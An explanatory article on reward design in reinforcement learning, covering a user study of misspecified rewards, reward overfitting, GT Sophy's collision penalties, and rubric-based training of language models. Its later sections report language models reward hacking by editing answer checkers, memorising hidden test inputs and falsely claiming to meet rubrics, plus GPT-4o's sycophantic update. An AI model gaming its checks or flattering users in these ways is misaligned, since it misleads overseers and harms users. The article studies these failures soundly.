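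People without technical training seem to make the same mistake. Booth and colleagues cite earlier work by Knox and Peter Stone, who found that non-experts teaching an agent through feedback also judged each moment without considering how their judgements would add up. So bringing in a domain expert may not help if the designer asks the wrong question. A racing driver who rates each situation on the track from −1 to 1 will give ratings like P25's, though better informed about racing. Asking the driver to compare whole laps avoids the problem, because each comparison takes the whole lap into account. Knox wonders whether the word "reward" contributes to the mistake.

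### Reasons for revising

Only two participants kept their first reward function, and participants tried about four on average. Half of them named an error at least once before making a change, as P5 did. Others were less systematic. P28 ranked the four states much as P25 had, then said of one, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value." Some repeated folklore they had heard, such as the claim that the scale of the rewards mattered.

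The students had only an hour, and training one agent took three to nine minutes on the researchers' own computer, depending on the algorithm, so nobody could test many ideas thoroughly. A professional team has weeks and would probably catch an agent that never eats. But it also works with more reward components, each of which must be weighed against the others, and it rarely has a way to compute the optimal policy. The 53% rate comes from students working on one toy problem, so it is little evidence of how many misspecified rewards get into real projects. The way the students chose their numbers carries over better, because rating states one at a time is not specific to food and water.

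Scoring recorded behaviour would have revealed P25's error within minutes. P25's reward function gives about −17 to an expert's run with the food nine steps away and 60 to the agent's run at the water, so the fault is in the reward function. The notebook's plots offered participants much of the same information, because they would have shown a return of 60 beside a task score of zero. But participants first had to train an agent in a hard layout and then notice the mismatch.

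### Spotting the mistake in other people's rewards

Two later studies are relevant to these results, although neither repeats the original experiment and both share authors with it. In the first, a 2025 test by Muslimani and colleagues, practitioners without the alignment score picked the better of two ready-made rewards 65% of the time. The task was Hungry Thirsty, and the rewards came from Booth's participants, sometimes rescaled or shifted. The researchers favoured pairs that included short-sighted rankings of the states.

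Guessing would have been right half the time, and six of the 11 practitioners did no better than that. Three got every choice right. Extra time didn't seem to help, because six people spent longer choosing without the alignment score than with it and still chose worse. Since the researchers had picked awkward pairs on purpose, the 65% says little about practitioners' judgement in general. It does suggest that many of them can't see this error by reading four numbers, even when they have a ranking of 12 example runs to compare them with. (That ranking came from the task metric and not from a human expert.)

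In the second, the Lunar Lander study, 10 of 11 participants chose dense rewards. This is weaker evidence of needless shaping than Booth's 97%, because Lunar Lander is harder to learn from a sparse reward.

In Muslimani and colleagues' appendix, the reward that encouraged crashing also seems to repeat P25's mistake in a new setting. It gave 100 for a safe landing and 5 for each step the side engine fired, so 20 steps of firing earned as much as landing safely. The published weights don't show what the participant was thinking, but a designer who had added up the engine rewards over a whole flight would probably not have chosen those weights.

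### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A misspecified reward has the wrong optimal policy, whatever algorithm the agent uses. Booth's team also studied overfitting, in which a reward works well with the algorithm and settings the designer tuned it on but poorly with others.

Call a combination of algorithm, settings and task a learning context. Let J(r, D) be the average task metric of agents trained on reward r in the set of contexts D. A reward r₁ is overfit to a smaller set of contexts D₁ if there is some other reward r₂ for which:

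J(r₁, D₁) > J(r₂, D₁), but J(r₁, D) < J(r₂, D)

The reward r₁ does better than r₂ where the designer tested it, but worse more generally. A reward can be overfit even if its optimal policy is correct, because J measures what agents actually learn.

To check for overfitting, the researchers trained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three standard neural-network algorithms (DDQN, PPO and A2C) with fixed settings. They counted a final reward as overfit if an earlier one from the same person did clearly better with at least one algorithm. This was true of 15 of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts.

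P20, for example, tried the reward (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1), in the order of the table of states. A DDQN agent trained on it avoided hunger for about 28 steps per episode. P20 then submitted (−5, 15, 5, 100), and the result fell to 0.2 steps. Divided by 100, the second reward is (−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1), which is not very different from the first. Multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change the optimal policy but can disrupt a neural network's training, so much of the drop may come from the size of the numbers.

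The figure of 15 out of 22 probably overstates the problem. "Clearly better" meant four more steps without hunger per episode, when good agents reached about 60. A typical participant had three unused rewards to test with three algorithms, which gave nine chances to find a clearly better result. Each was judged from ten training runs, so luck could account for some of the cases. The definition also requires the final reward to do better with the algorithm the participant had used, but the researchers discarded that algorithm and so didn't check this. By a stricter measure in the paper's appendix, which averages over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 people overfit. Those 24 appear to include the two who tried only one reward, so the fair comparison is 11 out of 22.

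### Testing thousands of rewards

The researchers also looked for overfitting without human designers. They let each of the four numbers take nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped the obviously wrong combinations, which left 5,196 reward functions. For each one, they trained ten agents with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that stores its estimates in a table. They then retrained all the agents with a different discount factor or learning rate (the learning rate sets how far each new experience shifts the estimates).

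Neural networks take longer to train, so for comparisons between algorithms they used 107 rewards that participants had written, all of them valid in easy layouts. They ranked the rewards by how long agents avoided hunger over the whole of training, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau-b, the statistic behind the alignment score:

| Rewards | Contexts compared | Correlation of rankings |
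| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

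How well a reward works in one context barely predicts how it will rank in another. In the most extreme case, the reward (−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1) kept DDQN agents from hunger for about 46 steps per episode and A2C agents for almost none. The researchers had picked this pair because the gap was so large, so they repeated the test with 30 new runs. The gap shrank but remained large, at about 28 steps against 3.

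Some of these low correlations may have causes other than overfitting. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is optimal, so the first three rows mix overfitting with a change of goal. Noise also lowers correlations. If many rewards perform about equally well, ranking them from ten training runs each gives a partly random order, so even two rankings from the same context would disagree. The paper doesn't report how closely two such rankings agree, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from changing the context.

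The noise seems to have mattered. The researchers tested the best reward for each context against the best rewards from other contexts, with 1,000 new runs each. The context's own best reward won 16 of the 18 comparisons. Both exceptions involved the reward (−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5), which had come first with a discount factor of 0.99. With a discount factor of 0.8, it beat that context's original winner by about 54 steps to 44, and with 0.5 it did about as well as the original winner.

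This reward is the task metric with different numbers. It gives one value when the agent is hungry and a larger one when it isn't, and ignores thirst. Because every episode lasts 200 steps, it has the same optimal policy as the metric for a given discount factor. The metric itself, (0, 0, 1, 1), was also the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C. So although the rankings as a whole barely agree, rewarding the goal itself did well in most of the contexts. This is good evidence for the textbook's advice on this task, where the goal is easy enough to learn from directly.

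Even then, the scale has to suit the algorithm. The reward (−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10) encodes the same goal. Q-learning agents trained with it avoided hunger for about 60 steps per episode, but A2C agents did so for only 12. When the researchers raised the learning rate, the reward (−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5) also did much worse than the winner, at about 27 steps compared with 38.

### When a team changes its algorithm

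Suppose a team spends months adjusting a racing reward until its agent is almost as fast as the expert driver. The team then switches to a newer learning algorithm but keeps the reward, and the agent falls behind again. The new algorithm may be worse, or the reward may suit the old one better. Running both algorithms on this reward can't settle the question, because the team tuned it with the old algorithm. The team needs to do a similar amount of reward tuning with the new algorithm and then compare lap times and crashes, since returns under different rewards aren't comparable.

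The same applies when researchers remove one part of an algorithm to find out whether it helps. If they tuned the reward with that part in place, performance may drop without it simply because the reward no longer fits the algorithm.

Scoring the expert's laps under the reward won't show whether the reward is overfit, because rescaling the weights doesn't change whether the expert or the agent scores higher. Even if the expert scores higher, changing the reward's scale may be the easiest fix, so the designer should not rule out editing the reward, as long as the edit doesn't change the goal.

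Booth's team, like Knox, recommends keeping the reward that defines the goal separate from whatever helps the agent learn. Designers will probably need to readjust the learning aids when the algorithm changes. Many practitioners may be mixing the two, since 13 of the 24 surveyed said they had changed a reward because an agent's performance had levelled off.

A team may not need to retune every weight. When Dierkes and colleagues varied the learning settings in Lunar Lander, the best weights for speed changed less than the best weight for distance, and the best weight for tilting hardly changed at all. A team could also permanently rule out any weights that fail under every setting. These results cover changes of settings within an algorithm, and switching to a new algorithm may affect more of the weights. The team would still need to test which of its own weights are sensitive, and testing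 a few early with a second algorithm would waste less time than finding out after months of tuning.

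## How agents respond to added penalties

Unlike Hungry Thirsty, which has simple rules, motor racing has rules that nobody has managed to write down exactly. Officials called stewards decide which collisions deserve a penalty. They overlook small accidental bumps and consider context, such as how the contact affected the cars. Sony's team had to turn that judgement into a numerical penalty for GT Sophy, and tried several versions before the agent raced in a way that experts would accept.

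### From any contact to the agent's own fault

Gran Turismo reports when two cars touch but not who is to blame, so the team first penalised the agent for every collision. MacAlpine and colleagues describe early tests against expert players at Polyphony Digital, the game's studio, in which the agent sometimes braked needlessly around other cars or gave way when one approached. An opponent who noticed this could have exploited it. Part of the problem was that the agent lost reward even when another car hit it, and the surest way to avoid such collisions is to stay away from other cars.

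To show the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with a very large collision penalty. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass, and drove around the track alone. This was a good response to its reward, because an agent driving alone still earns reward for progress and has no cars to hit.

The team then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a classifier on labelled collisions to identify the car at fault, but they had too few examples. So they wrote rules by hand, using those few examples and what stewards told them. Whatever rules they tried, the agent found ways to hit other cars without a penalty.

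Just over a week before the July 2021 race, Polyphony's drivers tested the latest agents. The agents rammed cars out of the way and blocked aggressively when others tried to pass. The drivers said stewards would disqualify these agents from the real event.

The stewards' advice may have been good. Rules of thumb about blame work for people who mostly aren't looking for exceptions, and a steward can still punish a new kind of foul. But an agent tries huge numbers of manoeuvres against a fixed formula, and training reinforces whatever goes unpunished.

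### The three penalties GT Sophy raced with

In the last week, the team went back to penalising any collision, but only lightly, and added heavier penalties for the worst ones. For contact with a single car, the total is:

penalty = w₁ × contact + w₂ × rear-end × (difference in velocity)² + w₃ × unsporting

The terms "contact", "rear-end" and "unsporting" equal 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Because the difference in velocity is squared, hitting a car at a relative speed of 10 metres per second incurs 100 times the penalty of hitting it at 1. The unsporting penalty applied only at the Circuit de la Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 km/h and collisions are harder to avoid. Wurman and colleagues had tried raising the any-collision penalty there, but the agent became very timid.

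According to the definitions in their paper, the three penalties cover these incidents:

| Incident | Any collision | Rear-end | Unsporting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another car runs into the back of the agent | Yes | No | No |
| The agent runs into the back of a car on a straight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent sideswipes a car on a straight | Yes | Only if that car is ahead | Yes |
| Another car hits the agent's side in a corner | Yes | Only if that car is ahead | Yes |

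The rule in the last row is unfair to the agent, which gets the unsporting penalty for almost any collision in a corner, even one that the other driver caused. But a rule that penalizes the agent for some collisions it didn't cause leaves fewer loopholes.

The penalties also overlap, since running into the back of a car on a straight at Sarthe triggers all three. This was deliberate, although Knox and colleagues list such redundancy as a warning sign of a badly designed reward. The any-collision penalty applies to every contact, and the other two add further penalties for bad driving without raising the penalty for all contact.

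The fixed penalty for contact can be small compared with the reward for progress. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, later trained an agent that drives from camera images, with a fixed penalty for contact and another for the squared difference in speed. The weights are 1 for progress, 3 for gaining ground on a nearby car, 6 for contact and 0.5 for the squared difference. If distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second, the fixed penalty for one step of contact cancels the reward for 6 metres of progress, which a car at 216 km/h covers in a single step. Gaining 2 metres on one opponent would also offset it. Hitting a car at a speed difference of 10 metres per second would add a further penalty of 50.

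In the July race, the stewards penalised GT Sophy's team only slightly more than the humans. That was far better than disqualification, but the reward was only part of what the developers had changed in the last week. They also changed some training settings, trained new agents and tested them carefully to choose the best.

Wurman and colleagues provided better evidence when they retrained the October agents with fewer collision penalties. The test drivers and stewards found even the version that lost only the any-collision penalty too aggressive, so the selective penalties were not enough by themselves.

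### Why the small penalty stopped causing timidity

The any-collision penalty had made the agent timid in the first tests, so bringing it back was a risk. Some invented numbers show why the same penalty can have different effects. Suppose an agent earns 100 per race if it fights for position and 60 if it lets everyone past and drives alone. When fighting for position, a clumsy agent touches other cars four times per race on average, and a skilled agent touches one every other race. An agent that drives alone touches nobody. Their expected rewards are:

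| Penalty per contact | Clumsy agent, fighting for position | Skilled agent, fighting for position | Either agent, driving alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 92 | 99 | 60 |
| 10 | 60 | 95 | 60 |
| 20 | 20 | 90 | 60 |
| 80 | −220 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | −300 | 50 | 60 |

An agent does better to pull over and avoid all contact once its total contact penalty exceeds the 40 points that racing adds. This happens above a penalty of 10 per contact for the clumsy agent, which averages four contacts, and above 80 for the skilled agent, which averages half a contact. At a penalty of 20, the clumsy agent should therefore pull over and the skilled one should race. If opponents ram the skilled agent so often that it also averages four contacts, its threshold drops to 10 as well.

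A small penalty can close a loophole. Suppose ramming a car gains the agent 8 points, and a fault rule deducts 50 points for one ram in ten. The expected penalty is 5 points, so ramming is worthwhile. Adding a 5-point penalty for any contact raises the expected penalty to 10 points, so ramming is no longer worthwhile. A skilled agent that averages one ordinary contact every two races loses only 2.5 points per race to the new penalty. The designer could instead raise the fault penalty above 80 points, but this would fail if the agent found a kind of ramming that the rule never detects.

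MacAlpine and colleagues attribute the agent's new confidence to its improved driving near other cars and its practice against better opponents. Larger networks, a better learning algorithm, more varied practice and a better description of the cars around it all improved its driving. An early version of that description gave only distances along a fan of virtual rays, so it could miss a car between two rays and didn't directly show whether a car ahead was slowing down. The final version listed the nearby cars in order, with the position and motion of each.

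In an interactive plot from the October race, the agent's estimates of future reward still favoured driving straight ahead when another car was alongside on a straight, even very close. The estimates dropped sharply only for steering into the other car. A less skilled agent can't distinguish these situations as well, so it has reason to treat any nearby car as a danger.

The team tested the role of practice opponents directly. Agents that trained against aggressive cars learned to avoid all other cars, because collisions were likely near them whatever the agents did. The team doesn't report a similar experiment that varied driving skill alone, so the role of skill is plausible but less well tested.

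### The same problem in other tasks

Designers of robots and simulated crowds must also choose how large to make a penalty. *OptLayer* (2017) compared collision penalties of 20, 100, 200 and 1,000 when training a robot arm. With a penalty of 20, the arm never learned to avoid collisions. With 1,000, it collided less but also explored less. Penalties of 100 and 200 earned similar rewards, but 200 led to half as many collisions.

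A collision penalty can help an agent even when collisions already slow it down. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) tested this on simulated pedestrians and found that a penalty of about 0.05 worked best. The pedestrians navigated worse when the penalty was much higher or lower.

The effect of a penalty can also depend on the agents' surroundings. *Imagined Potential Games* (2024) describes agents that have to pass each other in a narrow hallway. With a high collision penalty, they kept so far from the walls that they never entered the hallway. With a low one, they chose to collide, because they lost reward at every step when they backed up to let another agent through. Colliding makes sense if it ends the run. For example, if the penalty is 1 per step for waiting and 20 for crashing, an agent that expects to wait for 30 steps loses less reward by crashing.

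Some designers add one penalty to counteract another. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019) describes an agent that steers a ship and is penalized 2,000 for a collision. Under the first draft of the reward, the ship could have earned zero by staying somewhere safe, which was better than risking a collision. The researchers therefore subtracted a constant amount at every step, chosen so that a ship exactly on course with no obstacles nearby would receive zero net reward at a tenth of its top speed. A constant penalty could encourage crashing if the collision penalty were small, so a designer has to choose the two together.

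A small penalty can work well when the agent is already competent. *The One RING* (2024) trained a navigation agent to control indoor robots of many shapes. The agent had learned to avoid most collisions because they wasted time. Adding a penalty of 0.1 cut the collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03% and raised the share of runs without a collision from 46.9% to 60.6%. The agent also took more cautious routes.

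### Scoring higher than people without finishing

Races against expert drivers revealed GT Sophy's ramming. The agent's total reward would not have shown it, because the reward function did not penalise ramming.

A score can be misleading, as it was in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but they earn points by hitting targets along the route. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on these points. It found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored an average of 20% more than human players.

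OpenAI had assumed that the score reflected progress in the race and had included the game in an internal benchmark for learning algorithms. Anyone who saw only the benchmark results would have concluded that the agent was better at boat racing than people, and better than an agent that finished the race with fewer points. The human players did the task better but scored lower, so by Ng's test the reward must be wrong.

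Adding a penalty for crashes or fires would probably not have been enough. The agent might have learned to circle the lagoon more carefully, since the points there would still be available and finishing would still earn nothing extra. When an agent exploits a loophole, Knox and colleagues recommend removing whatever in the reward encourages the behavior. GT Sophy's designers did this for corner cutting by giving the agent no reward for progress while it was off the course and no passing bonus in the first and last chicanes at Sarthe. They also kept a penalty for leaving the course, but it had less incentive to offset.

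### When agents become more capable

Greater skill helped GT Sophy cope with a broad penalty, but it can also help an agent exploit a flawed reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this using nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID-19, giving insulin to a patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on each flawed reward and scored them on the true reward.

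For five of the nine rewards, larger agents did worse on the true goal. In four of those cases, performance dropped suddenly once the agent reached a certain size. One example involved a car joining a busy highway. The true goal was to shorten the average journey, but the agent earned reward for the average speed of all the cars. Small agents let the car join, which slowed the others slightly, while larger agents stopped it on the ramp.

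In a hypothetical example, all 20 cars travel at 20 metres per second if the car joins the traffic. If it stops instead, the other 19 travel at 22, which raises the average to 20.9 even though one car never arrives. An agent that hasn't discovered the benefit of stopping behaves well, so its designers get little warning that a more capable agent will stop the car.

Four of the nine rewards measured the right things but gave one of them too little weight, and only one of these four misled larger agents. The other five measured the wrong thing or left something out, and four of them misled larger agents. This suggests that wrong weights are less dangerous than wrong or missing measurements, but only weakly, because there were few cases and the researchers chose them all.

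Whether a flawed reward leads to worse performance in more capable agents also depends on whether "more capable" means larger or trained for longer. One Riverraid reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, and Pan and colleagues count it as harmless because larger agents did no worse. But when they trained an agent on it for longer, the agent's true performance rose and then fell.

Another Riverraid reward function favoured staying alive and penalised shooting. Larger agents generally shot less, survived longer and scored more points in the game, so the flawed reward did no harm. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, which let them survive without firing a shot. Like the GT Sophy agent that pulled over, they avoided a penalty by hardly taking part.

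Checking that a flawed reward usually agrees with the true one would not have prevented these failures, because the two were positively correlated in most of the tasks, even for agents that exploited the difference. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each detector they report did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

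### What later studies have changed

Later experiments with language models support the finding that the rewarded score can rise while real performance stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found this in text versions of small grid worlds built for safety research. But other studies have cast doubt on the idea that more capable agents generally hack their rewards more.

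Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave language models arithmetic puzzles that they could either solve or cheat on, for example by editing the program that checked the answer. Of eight models trained directly on this flawed reward, only two learned to cheat, and the others got better at the puzzles. The researchers then took models that hadn't cheated and trained them on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating, before reinforcement learning. Most of the larger models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and one cheated on 96% of the final test problems. The smaller models mostly didn't cheat, and neither did one of the larger ones. When the share of cheating examples was higher, some small models also cheated often. Earlier training seems to have mattered at least as much as model size.

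Two studies of coding agents found less hacking among stronger models. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents write large programs, gave them tests of individual features, and used hidden tests to check whether the features worked together. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. Even the strongest models scored somewhat lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, and the largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size.

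Zhao and colleagues call this whole gap reward hacking. Some of it was clearly deliberate, as when an agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs. But an agent that honestly tried and failed to connect the features would also have a gap. Stronger models may therefore score better partly because they are better programmers, so their scores may be weak evidence of how willing they are to cheat.

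*EvilGenie* (2025) tested for hacking more directly in coding problems. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones hacked less. According to the paper, though, hacking may just be moving to harder problems, which would fit with the larger gaps on larger programs in *SpecBench*.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) offers an explanation that could reconcile these results with Pan's. In its experiments, language models solved problems honestly for part of their training and then went back to hacking. On easier problems, one model stayed honest, while another, which got fewer right, still went back to hacking. The researchers also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update. The tighter the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. A more capable model may therefore hack less when it can earn enough reward by doing the task properly, just as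 a skilled racing agent gains less by pulling over. On the highway, doing the task properly earned less reward than stopping the car, so greater skill made things worse.

Designers may also get more warning before hacking starts than Pan and colleagues found. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tested whether models understood how their code would be judged, including what the flawed evaluator would accept. In its coding environment, visible hacking appeared only once a model showed measurable signs of this understanding. Designers could test for these signs during training, but the signs don't prove that hacking will follow, because safety training can partly suppress the hacking without removing the understanding.

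## Language models trained on expert-written grading criteria

A computer can check an arithmetic answer or run a program's tests, but it has no such check for advice about a fever or a contract. To train language models on such open-ended questions, developers increasingly use rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer to one question. A specialist, such as a physician or a lawyer, writes the criteria or edits a draft of them. During training, the language model answers the question, a second model (the grader) checks which criteria the answer meets, and the weighted total becomes the reward. If the trained model's answers still fall short of what specialists want, developers can change the criteria, the weights or the grader.

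Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward like this:

reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights)

Undesirable criteria have negative weights, but the formula ignores the minus signs, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Each answer gets one score, so the designer doesn't have to work out how rewards add up over hundreds of steps, which many people got wrong in Hungry Thirsty.

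### One question and three criteria

Suppose a user is six months pregnant, and a blood test has shown that her haemoglobin is slightly low. She is seeing her midwife tomorrow and wants to know why the level has dropped. The rubric has three criteria:

- States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy (weight 5).
- Advises the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action (weight 3).
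- Says that low haemoglobin in pregnancy never needs treatment (weight −2).

The first two are examples from *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). The third criterion, the weights and these four answers are invented:

| Answer | Score |
| --- | --- |
| A: explains correctly, in three sentences, that extra plasma dilutes the red cells | (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7 |
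| B: the same, plus a stock line about consulting a healthcare provider | (5 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 1 |
| C: the same as B, plus a page of diet tips, including the false claim that tea helps the body absorb iron | (5 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 1 |
| D: says only that blood changes in many ways during pregnancy, plus the stock line | 0.5 from a strict grader, 1 from a lenient one |

Answer B gains 0.3 by telling the user to do something she has already arranged. Answer C is worse than A because tea makes iron harder to absorb, but it scores higher since no criterion covers the mistake. If a physician would have written A, comparing the expert with the agent indicates that the reward is at fault.

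The physician could add a criterion for false medical advice with a weight of −5. Answer A would then score 12/15, or 0.8, and answer C would score 10/15, or 0.67, which puts them in the right order. But the grader would have to know that the claim about tea is false, which is harder than checking whether an answer contains a certain statement. Answer D has a different problem, because its rubric is adequate and only a lenient grader gives it full marks.

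### When the grader is too lenient

Mahmoud and colleagues separated these two problems in an experiment. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from a collection that other researchers had generated automatically. Each run used either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more advanced models from different companies also graded the answers, but their grades were not used in training. On medical questions, the weak grader agreed with this panel on 83% of criteria, and the strong grader agreed on 92%.

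Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit and calculated the share that all three panel members said the answer did not meet. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The graders' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, a criterion required several things, and the grader gave credit for only some of them. In the second, the grader credited a claim that the answer merely implied. In the third, it accepted a statement that was on the right topic but didn't make the required point, as with answer D. The strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, of the same kinds and in about the same proportions.

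The training reward under the weak grader did not reveal a problem, because it kept rising until the end of training or very near it. The researchers also tested the medical model on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak grader did best on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

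A smoothly rising reward is therefore weak evidence that training is going well. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) presents such curves as a sign of stable training for a medical model whose rubrics stayed fixed throughout. It also reports two more informative checks on the graders. The researchers compared the graders' decisions with doctors' on 200 criteria, and rescored the finished model's answers with different graders. The small grader used in training agreed with the doctors less often than GPT-4.1 did.

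Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They showed the model the rubric, let it write an answer, and measured how likely the same model would have been to write that answer without seeing the rubric:

Δ = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question and rubric)]

The average is per token, the small unit of text that a language model produces. Δ is normally negative and gets closer to zero as the model learns to satisfy the rubric without being prompted to. In every run, Δ came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. A team could use Δ to decide when to stop training, though it doesn't identify which criteria the model is exploiting.

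### When the rubric leaves something out

A better grader doesn't help if the rubric omits part of what makes an answer good. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model's answers before and after training with the strong grader. Judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't.

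On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers improved by 1.07 points for completeness but worsened by 0.85 points for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. The scores would change this way if the model had learned to write answers like C.

This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% was for being correct or leaving out something undesirable. During training, the share of criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should include, but they can't list every false or irrelevant thing it might add.

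These findings are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether giving more weight to correctness would fix the problem. They ran each training configuration only once, so chance could account for some of the differences. The judges were language models, which may share blind spots. Each judge agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts usually agree with one another, but that doesn't show that the judges would agree with physicians about which whole answer is better.

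Rubrics written by physicians aren't necessarily better balanced. In HealthBench, about 76% of the weight still rewards including something. The model trained with the strong grader kept improving on HealthBench until the end of training, but judges who didn't use the rubric preferred the original model's answers there too.

### Revising the grader or the criteria

Researchers can respond to an exploit by changing the grader's instructions and leaving the rubric alone. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model whose answers increasingly stated that they satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user had requested. The grader often accepted these claims. The researchers told the grader to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. Regrading the answers this way lowered the average score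 from 0.83 to 0.40.

Late in training, all eight of the model's answers received full marks on 41.2% of questions. The rubric scores no longer distinguished between those answers, so they provided no signal for improving them. The stricter grader would restore some differences. However, these figures come from regrading existing answers, so they measure only how inflated the scores were. A model trained with the new grader might learn to write sentences that are easy to quote but otherwise useless.

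Other teams add criteria that penalise the exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 project, AdvancedIF, in which models wrote long evaluations of their own work to fool the grader. The project's researchers proposed criteria against this. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes DR Tulu, a system for training models to research questions, which looks for new exploits throughout training and generates negative criteria for them. This could close loopholes faster than a person could, but each new criterion still covers only behaviour that has already been detected. Sony's rules about blame for collisions had the same weakness.

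*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead makes the rubric less predictable. At each training step, a program removes a random selection of criteria and scores all the answers to a question on those that remain. Removing 30% to 50% worked best. When scored by a stronger judge than the one used in training, answers improved by up to 3% on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, and up to 7% on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The gains are modest, but the method requires few extra resources. It doesn't add missing criteria, so it would not penalise the false claim about tea.

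*RubricArmor* (2026) makes this objection to methods that act only during training, and tries to fix the rubric before training starts. This should prevent a wasted training run when the defect is visible in advance, but it may help less with exploits that nobody thinks of until a model finds them.

### Do experts prefer the answers?

*ClinAlign* (2026) provides some direct evidence that physicians can improve a rubric. It compared models trained on machine-drafted medical rubrics with models trained on versions that physicians had edited. Both helped, but the edited rubrics helped more, especially on HealthBench. The paper attributes this to physicians removing ambiguity and correcting criteria that specified the wrong thing. It also reports more consistent advice about when a patient needs urgent care and less exploitation of vague criteria.

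Physicians may not need to edit every rubric. ClinAlign extracted general principles and used them to generate rubrics for the same 7,034 questions. Models trained on these rubrics did about as well as models trained on the physicians' versions, and sometimes slightly better. Generating rubrics for another 16,872 questions from real users brought further gains.

Those results are benchmark scores, though, and a model can score well on a rubric while giving answers that people like less. Two medical experts, who didn't know which method had produced which criteria, found those from *ConRub-Med* (2026) more clinically relevant than those from a single language model. But the experts didn't judge the trained model's answers, which were tested on benchmarks.

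*CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on decisions about hospital patients, has a more suitable design. Two orthopaedic surgeons and two family doctors compared answers without knowing which model had written them. They then edited the rubric for each case, and the team later checked its grader against their judgements. Other projects could copy this sequence, but two physicians per specialty are too few to show more than a tentative preference. The team also used the physicians' annotations to adapt the grader's instructions, so the grader's agreement with these four is weaker evidence that it would agree with others.

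The case for involving physicians in writing rubrics is fairly good, but it is based mostly on scores from other rubrics. To show that physicians prefer the resulting answers, researchers would need larger blinded comparisons, ideally with physicians who did not help write the rubrics.

### The GPT-4o update

Rubrics are one possible source of reward, and companies often combine several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how such a combination went wrong in an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

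The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, along with other changes, including some involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably added to the sycophancy because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

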